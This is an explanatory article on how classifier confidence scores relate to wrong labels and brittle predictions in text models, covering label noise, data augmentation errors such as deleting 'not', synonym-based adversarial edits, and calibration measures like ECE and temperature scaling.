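# Classifier confidence as evidence of wrong labels and brittle predictions in text models trained on augmented data

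## What a confidence score says about a label and a prediction

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or topics for news stories. It learns from a training set of texts, each with a recorded label. With every prediction, a modern classifier also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, which helps users decide how far to trust the prediction. Engineers also sort training sets by these scores to find wrong labels, and compare scores before and after small changes of wording to find brittle predictions, which change when a text is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

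Wrong labels are a particular worry with data augmentation, in which a program enlarges the training set by editing existing texts. Usually nobody checks the labels of the edited texts. Suppose an annotator has marked the sentence "The film is not good" as negative. An augmentation program deletes "not" and copies the label, so the training set now also contains "The film is good", wrongly labeled negative. The first sentence is the parent text and the second is an augmented text. *CoBA* (2025) describes a tool that makes almost the same edit on purpose, changing "it is not great" to "it is great" in an IMDB film review, because those words decide the review's class.

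### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that for class *k* with logit *z*<sub>k</sub>:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

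Suppose a classifier that has never trained on "The film is good" gives it a logit of 2.0 for positive and −1.5 for negative. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of about 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative.

| Class | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | Logit margin | Loss if this is the recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.0 | 7.39 | 97.1% | 3.5 | 0.03 |
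| Negative | −1.5 | 0.22 | 2.9% | −3.5 | 3.53 |

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the largest softmax probability, which is that of the predicted class. Here it is 97.1%. The confidence in the given label is the probability of the label recorded in the dataset, here only 2.9%. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) calls this quantity "self-confidence" and treats a low value as a rough sign of a label error. The two numbers are equal whenever the classifier predicts the recorded label, which is probably why people mix them up.

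The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the given label. For the augmented text, it is −ln 0.0293, or about 3.53. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the training set, so it pushes up the confidence in every given label, including the wrong ones.

The logit margin is a class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes it for the recorded label, so a negative margin means that some other class has a higher logit. With two classes, the margin *m* and the loss determine each other, since the loss equals ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>). With three or more, the same margin can correspond to different losses. If the recorded label ties with one other class and a third has a much lower logit, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69.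 If all three classes tie, the margin is still 0 but the loss is about 1.10.

### One score, three questions

The softmax does not use the recorded label. If someone corrected the label of "The film is good" to positive, a classifier that had never trained on the sentence would still give it 97.1%. People use the score to answer three questions: whether the recorded label is right, whether the prediction is right, and whether the prediction would survive a small edit. For this augmented text, the label is wrong and the prediction is right, but the score does not show whether the prediction would survive an edit.

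When a two-class prediction disagrees with the recorded label, exactly one of them is right, but the score doesn't show which. A classifier that reacts to the word "good" and ignores "not" would also score the parent text, "The film is not good", as strongly positive, so the parent's correct label would have the same large loss as the copy's wrong one. When the label and prediction agree, both may be wrong, and high confidence in the label doesn't distinguish that case from one where both are right.

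To use a confidence score as evidence, we need some knowledge of how often the model is right at that confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In the example of Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and temperature scaling is a common way to shrink it. Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the chance that a label it contradicts is wrong also depends on how many labels in the dataset are wrong. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, and that label errors and prediction errors occur independently. Among texts classified at 97.1% confidence, the classifier will correctly contradict a wrong label in about 1.9% of cases and mistakenly contradict a right label in about 2.8%, so only about 40% of the contradicted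 labels are wrong. If 20% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, that share rises to 89%.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. *Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that a calibrated score need not be close to the true probability for an individual input. For example, a classifier might assign a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 reviews, of which 50 are plainly worded and 50 contain negations. If it gets all 50 plain reviews right and 30 of the others, it is right on 80 of the 100, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence. But 0.8 is too low for the plain reviews and too high for those with negations.

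A prediction is robust if it stays correct under label-preserving edits, which change a text's wording but leave its original label correct. A confidence score on one text cannot measure robustness, because robustness also depends on the model's predictions for the edited versions. If the classifier that gave "The film is good" 97.1% positive gave "The film is decent" only 40%, its first prediction would be confident and correct but brittle.

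Stability is desirable only when the edit preserves the label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey, separates such edits from those that change the correct label, where a robust model should change its prediction too. A classifier that answers "positive" both with and without the "not" is stable, but it is wrong in one of the two cases. The survey also notes that many edits researchers had assumed to be label-preserving were not. A robustness test can therefore contain wrong labels, just as an augmented training set can.

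### Random, class-dependent and text-dependent noise

Label noise is the general term for recorded labels that differ from the correct ones. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, describe it with a transition matrix. Each entry is the probability that a text *x* whose true class is *c* has the recorded label *c̃*:

$$T_{\tilde{c}c}(x) = P(y = \tilde{c} \mid y_{\text{true}}(x) = c)$$

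If the noise is random, every text is equally likely to have a wrong label, whatever its class or wording, as when an annotator's finger slips. Researchers often call this symmetric or uniform noise.

In class-dependent noise, error rates depend only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of a picture of a leopard, which is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". In a set of film reviews, 10% of the negative ones might have a wrong label, compared with only 2% of the positive ones.

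Text-dependent noise, also called feature-dependent or instance-dependent noise, has error rates that vary with the text. It is typical of automatic labelling. One rule in the benchmark that Chibane and colleagues use marks any IMDB review containing "pleasant" as positive, so a review that called a film "anything but pleasant" would get the wrong label. About 26% of the labels in that dataset are wrong after the outputs of all its rules are combined by vote.

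Automatic edits produce the same kind of noise. A program that deletes one word at random from the negative sentence "The film is not good" has a one in five chance of deleting "not", which leaves a positive sentence with a negative label. No single deletion turns "The film is slow and dull", which is also negative, into praise.

Experimenters often add noise artificially, and it is worth checking which kind. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, add all three kinds to text datasets at rates of 20% and 40%. Their class-dependent version moves a label only to the next class in order. In a two-class dataset such as SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, a label can move only to the other class, so this version is the same as random noise.

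The kind of label noise seems to affect accuracy a good deal. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, cite earlier work in which BERT, a widely used language model, withstood high rates of random noise. They trained it on Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines that were labeled automatically using word lists, such as a list of African countries and capitals for the class "Africa". Accuracy on Hausa fell from 82.7% with clean labels to 47.0% with the automatic ones, and on Yorùbá from 76.2% to 64.7%. Half of the Hausa training labels and a third of the Yorùbá ones were wrong, so the amount of noise must explain part of the drop. But *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports significantly lower accuracy even at small noise levels when the errors depend on the input and fall on examples whose true class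 is clearest.

How to read a confidence score depends on whether the label errors are random or depend on the text. Random errors have no pattern, so a model that learns from the correct labels around them will tend to contradict them. Text-dependent errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### In-sample and out-of-sample scores

The 97.1% in the running example is an out-of-sample score, meaning that the classifier had not trained on the sentence. An in-sample score comes from a model that trained on the text it is scoring, so the model may have fitted the wrong label. Training on "The film is good" with the label negative raises the negative logit and lowers the positive one. If training continues until the two logits have swapped values, the confidence in the wrong label is 97.1% and the loss is 0.03. The model has then memorised the wrong label, and the score no longer gives any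 sign of the error.

Pleiss and colleagues note that large networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. Networks tend to fit correct labels first and wrong ones later, which Yuan and colleagues call the memorising effect, so it matters when in training confidence is measured.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured the change on photographs with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two passes through the training data, the model's predictions disagreed with the recorded labels on 39.5% of the images, almost exactly the share of wrong labels. After forty passes, they disagreed on 0.6%.

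They also trained two language models on SST-2 with random noise in 40% of the labels, then ranked the training texts by each final model's loss. The AUC of such a ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. It was about 0.57 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The usual remedy is cross-validation. Agro and Aldarmaki split the noisy training set into several parts, train a model on all but one, and compute the loss on the part left out. They repeat this until every text has a loss from a model that never trained on it. Chibane and colleagues describe a similar method, out-of-bag scoring, which trains many models on different subsets of the data. Each text's score is the average confidence in its given label across the models that did not train on it.

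Confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues' method for finding label errors from out-of-sample probabilities, can detect these errors much better than in-sample loss. In Li and colleagues' tests on eleven noisy image datasets, it reached a mean AUC of 0.97, compared with about 0.85 for the final model's in-sample loss. It required four extra training runs.

Augmented data complicates out-of-sample scoring. If a program has made ten near-copies of one parent text, all with the same wrong label, a random split will put some of them in the training part and others in the held-out part. The scores for the held-out copies are technically out-of-sample, but the model was trained on nearly the same text with the same wrong label. Keeping a parent and all its copies in the same part avoids this.

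Out-of-sample scores do not help when unrelated texts share an error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared confident learning with a human review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents. The reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning, using out-of-sample scores from eleven different models, estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong. Its estimates were probably lower because the training pages contained the same mistakes as the test pages, and the models had learned them. An augmentation program that deletes "not" from hundreds of different reviews could likewise teach a classifier its errors.

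## How automatic edits give training texts wrong labels

Data augmentation depends on edits that keep the label correct. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but in text a single word can decide the class. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, use "safety" to mean the probability that an augmentation method leaves the label correct. None of the common methods guarantees that the label will stay correct.

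### The main methods and how they fail

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, short for "easy data augmentation", introduced a set of four simple edits that many researchers still use as a baseline. For each copy of a sentence, the program picks one of the four at random:

- Synonym replacement exchanges some of the words for synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary.
- Random insertion takes a synonym of a random word in the sentence and puts it at a random position.
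- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words.
- Random deletion drops each word with a fixed probability.

Back-translation uses a translation system to turn a sentence into another language and back, which usually changes some of the wording. A language model such as BERT can fill a blank in a text with a word that fits the context, and a chat model can paraphrase a text or write a new one for a given label.

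Each method can spoil a label, as these invented examples show.

| Method | Parent text | Copied label | Augmented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The film is funny | Positive | The film is fishy |
| Random insertion | See this film about awful parents | Positive | See this terrible film about awful parents |
| Random swap | The film is clever, not dull | Positive | The film is dull, not clever |
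| Random deletion | The film is not good | Negative | The film is good |
| Back-translation | The film is wicked | Positive | The film is evil |
| Filling a blank | The film is boring | Negative | The film is great |
| Paraphrasing | Oh great, another car chase | Negative | Another great car chase |

Synonym replacement can go wrong when a word has several senses. "Funny" can mean amusing or suspicious, and the dictionary has synonyms for both. One of Wei and Zou's examples changes "a sad, superior human comedy" to "a lamentable, superior human comedy". A sad comedy may be good, but "lamentable" sounds like a complaint. Replacement and insertion skip stop words (very common words such as "the"), and lists of stop words often include "not". Swap and deletion can affect any word, including "not".

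Errors in back-translation are harder to notice because the output is usually fluent. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, 2021) points out that a mistranslated sentiment word can be the only error in a translation, and proposes a measure to catch such cases. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) cites studies in which automatic translations matched human sentiment labels only about 60% of the time. Translation systems have since improved. In *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023), sentiment classifiers had a median accuracy of 65% on tweets in their original languages and 70% on English translations by Google Translate, although accuracy fell for four languages, including Russian and Portuguese. Different languages had different classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence that the labels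 survived translation.

When a language model writes new texts for a label, some of them may not fit that label. In *PromptAug*, Warke, Hasibi and colleagues (2025) generated social media comments in six classes of conflict, including teasing, sarcasm and harassment. One comment generated as harassment only teased someone about an outdated phone, and another was a victim's reply to harassment. A different method, in which a model rephrases existing comments, turned a sarcastic comment into plain criticism. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

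### How often deletion removes "not"

The risk from deletion is easy to calculate. Suppose that a program copies "The film is not good" and drops each word with probability 0.1. One copy keeps "not" with probability 0.9, and two copies both keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. There is therefore a 19% chance that at least one of them loses it. For a deletion probability *p* and *n* copies, the formula is:

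$$P(\text{at least one copy loses "not"}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A copy becomes praise if it loses "not" but keeps "good", which has a 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, chance of happening. The chance that at least one of two copies becomes praise is about 17%. A copy that loses both words expresses no opinion, so neither label fits.

Making more copies of a parent text raises the chance that at least one is damaged, but the expected share of copies without "not" stays at 10%.

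Wei and Zou recommend more copies and weaker edits for smaller datasets. The next table shows the formula's results for their settings. The fourth column is for a program that makes every copy by deletion. The last column is for a program that has a one-in-four chance of using deletion for each copy, as EDA does.

| Original training texts | Deletion probability | Copies per text | Chance of losing "not" at least once, deletion only | Same chance with all four EDA edits |
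|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 | 56% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 34% | 10% |
| 5,000 or more | 0.1 | 4 | 34% | 10% |

The last column counts only deletions, so it leaves out the damage that swaps and bad synonyms can do.

EDA changes more words in longer sentences because Wei and Zou expect long sentences to keep their class despite more edits. The chance of losing a particular "not" doesn't depend on the length of the text, but losing it is less likely to make the label wrong in a long review, where other sentences usually express the same opinion. Wrong labels are most likely in short texts whose label depends on one word.

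### Wrong labels inherited from the parent

Even a safe edit spreads an error if the original text's label is wrong. Suppose an annotator marks "The film is a delight" as negative by mistake. With sixteen edited copies of each text, the setting for a dataset of 500 texts, the training set will contain seventeen wrong labels from that mistake.

If every parent has the same number of copies and no edit changes the correct class, the share of wrong labels stays constant: 10 errors among 500 texts become 170 among 8,500. In practice, the copies combine old and new errors. Let *e* be the share of parents with wrong labels and *f* the chance that an edit reverses the correct class. If there are two classes and the two kinds of error are independent, the share of copies with wrong labels is:

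$$e(1-f) + (1-e)f$$

An edited copy has a wrong label if its parent text's label was wrong and the edit kept the class, or if the parent's label was right and the edit reversed the class. If the parent's label was wrong and the edit reversed the class, the copy's label is right by accident. If 2% of the parents have wrong labels and 5% of the edits reverse the class, 6.8% of the copies have wrong labels.

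Engineers often augment only the rarest classes, which gives the labeling errors in those classes more weight. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, enlarged the five rarest of 27 emotion classes in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. The rarest, grief, had 75 examples. If six of those labels were wrong and a program expanded the class fivefold, the class would have 30 wrong labels, while the number in the common classes stayed the same.

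The training data also contains less evidence against inherited errors than against new ones. When deletion removes "not" from one copy, the parent and most of the other copies still contain it and are correctly labelled "negative". Training on these texts may make the model less confident in the damaged copy's label. When the parent's label is wrong, the parent and all its copies reinforce the same error.

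The parent and the edit are therefore worth recording for every augmented text. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (2024) describes a tool that helps people look for wrong labels in augmented data. Its users found the grouping of texts by shared edits to be the most useful feature.

### Evidence that labels survive

To test whether EDA preserves labels, Wei and Zou trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of text model, to sort statements into pros and cons, using no augmented data. They then made nine edited copies of each test sentence and ran the originals and copies through the network. The network's last dense layer outputs a list of numbers that represents each sentence, and they plotted these lists in two dimensions using a method called t-SNE. The copies lay close to their originals, so they concluded that most copies had kept their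 labels.

But the plot shows only that the network treated the copies much like their parents. A network that ignores "not" would place "The film is not good" and "The film is good" almost on top of each other. So the test is least able to find a changed label when the network does not detect the change. A few percent of wrong labels would also be hard to see in the plot.

A more direct test is to have people relabel the augmented texts. In *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* (2021), annotators rescored up to 165 augmented texts per method, with the texts from all methods shuffled together in one file. The texts were based on children's answers to a test of how well they understand other people's thoughts. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), three annotators labeled 50 augmented sentence pairs per method for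 entailment (whether one sentence follows from the other), without knowing which method had produced each pair. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky checked a random tenth of their augmented news texts, reviews and user requests.

| Study | Task | Method | Labels still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* | Scoring children's answers | Better methods | Over 94% |
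| | | Worse methods | Under 83% |
| *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies* | Entailment | Synonym replacement | 82.0% |
| | | Text swap | 84.0% |
| | | Filling blanks with a language model | 88.1% |
| | | Paraphrasing | 92.9% |
| Cegin and colleagues | News topics, sentiment, user requests | Word insertion and replacement | 95–97% |
| | | Back-translation | 98–99% |
| | | Paraphrasing with a large language model | 100% |

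Much of the variation probably comes from differences between the tasks. Changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't affect the sentiment of a review, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not. The back-translation figure is less impressive because about 80% of the texts that Cegin and colleagues obtained this way were duplicates. Newer methods for difficult tasks still make errors. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) reports that 89 of 100 augmented question-answering examples checked by hand were valid.

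Sometimes an edited text has no clear label. Warke and colleagues had two researchers independently label a sample of augmented conflict comments. The two agreed on only 46% of the EDA texts, compared with 67% of the PromptAug texts. Part of the disagreement comes from the classes, because one person may read a comment as teasing and another may read it as trolling. But the researchers also found EDA texts whose sentences were too garbled to interpret.

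### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Two well-known studies of adversarial attacks, in which a program replaces words until a classifier changes its prediction, seem to contradict each other.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that matter most to a classifier's prediction and replaces them with similar words of the same part of speech. It rejects a replacement if an automatic measure finds the new sentence too different from the original. They mixed 100 edited sentences from film reviews with the originals and asked two native English speakers to label each sentence. The labels for the original and edited versions agreed in 92% of cases. The judges also rated how similar the two versions were, giving an average of 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

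With only 100 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The edits may not have changed the correct label in all of the other 8%, because people sometimes disagree about unedited reviews too.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged TextFooler and three similar attacks much more harshly. They estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 single-word replacements rather than whole edited texts. The workers saw each changed word highlighted in a short stretch of text and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with between 3% and 13% for the other attacks.

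To get from single words to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues assumed that replacements are independent and that a text keeps its meaning only if every replacement is acceptable. If *q* is the share of acceptable replacements and *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that replace *i* words, then:

$$P(\text{meaning preserved}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For example, if *q* is 0.24 and a text has three replacements, the probability is 0.24³, or 1.4%. The estimate for TextFooler, averaged over attacks of different lengths, was about 4%.

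The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the replacements are independent. If acceptable replacements tend to occur together, because some texts are easier to reword than others, more texts keep their meaning. If the three replacements were always all good or all bad, the probability would be 24% rather than 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues recognise that the replacements are not independent, but argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high, partly because readers probably become less forgiving as the changes add up. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but the low ratings for single words are still good evidence that these attacks often change the meaning.

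This is compatible with 92% agreement on labels, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. If a program changes "The film is brilliant" to "The film is pleasant", the meaning is different but the review is still positive. With only two classes, many sentences with different meanings share a label.

The similarity score of 0.91 is harder to reconcile with the harsher estimate. The two studies used different datasets and attacked different classifiers, but how they presented the question may matter more. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people comparing two long texts that differ by a few words may not look closely at the details. Highlighting the changed word makes them look more closely.

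The 92% figure is more relevant to training data, where the label matters most. But it doesn't estimate how often EDA keeps labels correct, because TextFooler picks words that mislead a classifier and checks sentence similarity, whereas EDA picks words at random and doesn't check the result.

Many of the "synonyms" in such edits are not synonyms in context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that, like EDA, takes its synonyms from WordNet. About 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, but WordNet also offers "urge", from the sense of recommending a course of action. The percentages are rough because an automatic tool, which can make mistakes, decided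 which sense each word had. The attack also looks for replacements that fool the classifier, which may favor bad ones.

Language models did no better at finding synonyms. When Chiang and Lee had BERT suggest 30 words for each blank, the 30 included on average only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Most were other words that fit the sentence. The texts were news stories, and a badly chosen word often leaves a story's topic unchanged. But changing "boring" to "great" in a review produces a fluent sentence with the wrong label.

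### What wrong labels cost and what augmentation gains

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FlipDA*, measured how much harm the wrong labels do. They trained two pretrained language models, DeBERTa and ALBERT, on an entailment task with only 32 original examples. Adding EDA copies lowered the accuracy of both. They then checked the copies by hand and either replaced the wrongly labeled ones with the original texts or corrected their labels.

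| Training data | DeBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 81.95% | 61.40% |
| EDA | 77.38% | 58.33% |
| EDA, wrongly labeled copies replaced with originals | 80.75% | 59.39% |
| EDA, wrong labels corrected | 83.39% | 61.07% |

For DeBERTa, replacing the wrongly labeled copies recovered about three-quarters of the loss, and correcting them made the augmented data better than no augmentation. For ALBERT, even the corrected data gave no gain. The corrections involved some judgement, such as when Zhou and colleagues gave the label "not entailment" to texts that no one could understand. This is one small experiment, but it shows that wrong labels, and not just clumsy wording, can cause much of the damage.

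Augmentation can improve accuracy on simpler tasks despite its errors. Wei and Zou reported average gains of 3.0 percentage points with 500 training texts and 0.8 points with full datasets. They used networks without pretraining and expected much less benefit for pretrained models such as BERT.

Longpre, Wang and DuBois confirmed this on six datasets in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020). They tried EDA and back-translation and reported the better result. BERT gained 1.1 points with 500 training texts and 0.6 with the full sets, which had fewer than 10,000 texts each. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, lost 0.1 points with 500 texts and gained almost nothing with the full sets. The augmented models did no better than this even with twice as many tuning runs in total. Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already exposes a model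 to the variety of wording that augmentation is meant to add.

Later studies found mixed but mostly modest gains. Cegin and colleagues found that paraphrases from large language models clearly beat cheaper word insertion only when there were about 5 to 20 original texts per class. In *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (2025), generated data improved every model except RoBERTa-large. In Warke and colleagues' tests on conflict comments, PromptAug raised BERT's accuracy from 70% to 72%, a statistically significant gain, while EDA's increase to 71% was not significant.

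Duplicating texts unchanged can provide some of the benefit of rewording them. As a control, Radliński and colleagues duplicated the texts in the rare emotion classes. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its true examples that the model finds. Duplication raised one model's average F1 from 0.467 to 0.484, which is more than half of the gain from the best back-translation, which reached 0.497.

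Higher accuracy also does not show that the labels are right. In the same experiments, GPT-4-turbo's back-translations had an average similarity of only 0.15 to their parent texts, compared with 0.87 for those from the translation service DeepL. Either many of GPT-4-turbo's back-translations were barely related to their parents, or the researchers compared the wrong pairs. Training on them still raised F1 to 0.482. Similarly, Pluščec and Šnajder cite a finding that random swap and deletion improve models more than synonym replacement and insertion do, although swap and deletion are less safe.

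*Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (Mayaleh and Mayaleh, 2026) reports a far larger gain. BERT's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 97.1% after augmentation doubled a set of 5,000 IMDB reviews. The back-translated reviews were almost identical to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.9999, yet adding them raised the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, from 83% to 98%. This is good reason to doubt the results, because near-duplicates of the training texts should not help that much with unseen reviews.

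Mayaleh and Mayaleh write that they augmented only the training data and used a tenth of the data for testing. But BERT's test results cover 1,000 texts, a tenth of the doubled dataset, whereas a tenth of the original reviews would be 500. The training set probably contained copies of the test reviews, which the models could recognise.

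## Checking whether the confidence scores can be read as probabilities

The classifier in the running example gives "The film is good" a 97.1% probability of being positive. To find out whether the classifier is right about 97% of the time at that confidence, an engineer needs texts it never trained on, with labels that people have checked. The engineer should set aside original texts for this before augmentation, so that none of their edited copies end up in the training set.

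The engineer runs the classifier on the held-out texts, groups the predictions by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented results for 1,000 reviews and two classes.

| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 65 | 65% | 10 | 1.0 |
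| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 71 | 71% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 75 | 75% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 160 | 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 455 | 91% | 6 | 3.0 |

A reliability diagram groups predictions by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. In this example, the two groups with the lowest confidence are above the diagonal and the two with the highest are below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each group contains. Half of these reviews are in the highest-confidence group, so the gap between its accuracy and confidence matters more than the larger gap in the lowest-confidence group.

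Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the sizes of the groups into account. For *n* texts in groups *B*<sub>1</sub> to *B*<sub>M</sub>, it is:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is a group's accuracy and conf is its average confidence. The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 5.6 percentage points.

A low ECE does not mean that a classifier is useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the share of positive texts. If half of the texts are positive, it is 50% confident every time and right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. It makes sense to report accuracy alongside ECE.

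### How the number of groups changes the result

If the engineer put all 1,000 reviews in one group, the average confidence would be 85.0% and the accuracy 82.6%. The ECE would be only 2.4 points, because underconfidence in some of the original groups would partly cancel overconfidence in others.

Using too many groups makes ECE too high, because each group then has few texts and ECE counts chance differences between accuracy and confidence as miscalibration. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence. In a group of 100 texts, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average. In a group of ten, the average difference is about 10 points.

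Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive an error bound in which the two effects balance when the number of groups grows with the cube root of the number of texts, so eight times as many texts would justify only twice as many groups. The result does not give a starting number of groups, and many studies simply use 15.

ECE also depends on where the boundaries between groups are set. Some studies give each group an equal range of confidence, and others give each group an equal number of predictions. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, tried both on a skin-lesion classifier, with 15 groups each time. The ECE was 1.7 points with equal ranges and 3.5 with equal numbers. ECE figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the grouping is the same.

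Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error without some assumption about the model or the data. They propose rankECE, which measures calibration without grouping the predictions. It sorts the texts by their predicted probability of being positive and subtracts that probability from each label, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0. It then multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products. The average should be close to zero if the model is calibrated, and positive if neighbouring predictions tend to be wrong in the same direction. In tests that included Amazon and Yelp reviews, rankECE came closer to the true error than grouping did. However, it estimates the squared error, so its values are not comparable with ordinary ECE.

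### Three ways to rescale confidence

Neural networks are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one of their image experiments, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stage of training when test loss rose.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying the softmax:

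$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The engineer chooses the temperature *T* that gives the lowest average loss on held-out texts. At *T* = 2, the logits for "The film is good" change from 2.0 and −1.5 to 1.0 and −0.75, and the confidence falls from 97.1% to 85.2%. The positive logit is still larger, so the prediction stays the same. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence.

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. With two classes and a logit margin *m* for the positive class, the new probability of positive is:

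$$p_{\text{positive}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(am + b)}}$$

Setting *a* to 1/*T* and *b* to 0 gives temperature scaling. A nonzero *b* shifts all the probabilities towards one class, which helps if the classifier favours the other too much, but it can also change which class is predicted. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.5, the running example falls to 77.7% positive, but a review with a margin of 0.8 falls from 69% to 47.5%, so its predicted class becomes negative.

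Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. It fits the steps to minimize the squared error between the new scores and the held-out labels. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 71% in one group of 100 texts and 69% in the next group of 100, where its confidence is higher. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and assign 70% to both. This method could also correct the invented results above, where confidence is too low at one end and too high at the other. A single temperature moves every confidence score in the same direction, so it could not correct both ends.

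The extra flexibility does not always help. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on text datasets, using older types of network. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | No rescaling | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 6.71 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 |
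| Reuters news, eight topics | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, and both methods made its calibration slightly worse. The result is worth measuring on texts that were not used for fitting.

A temperature that works for one kind of text may not work for another. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, trained two pretrained text models on one emotion dataset at a time and tested them on others. The average ECE was 19.5 points for one model and 22.6 for the other. Fitting temperatures on the models' own datasets lowered it to between 10 and 12 points, while fitting them on labeled texts from the new datasets lowered it to 5.9.

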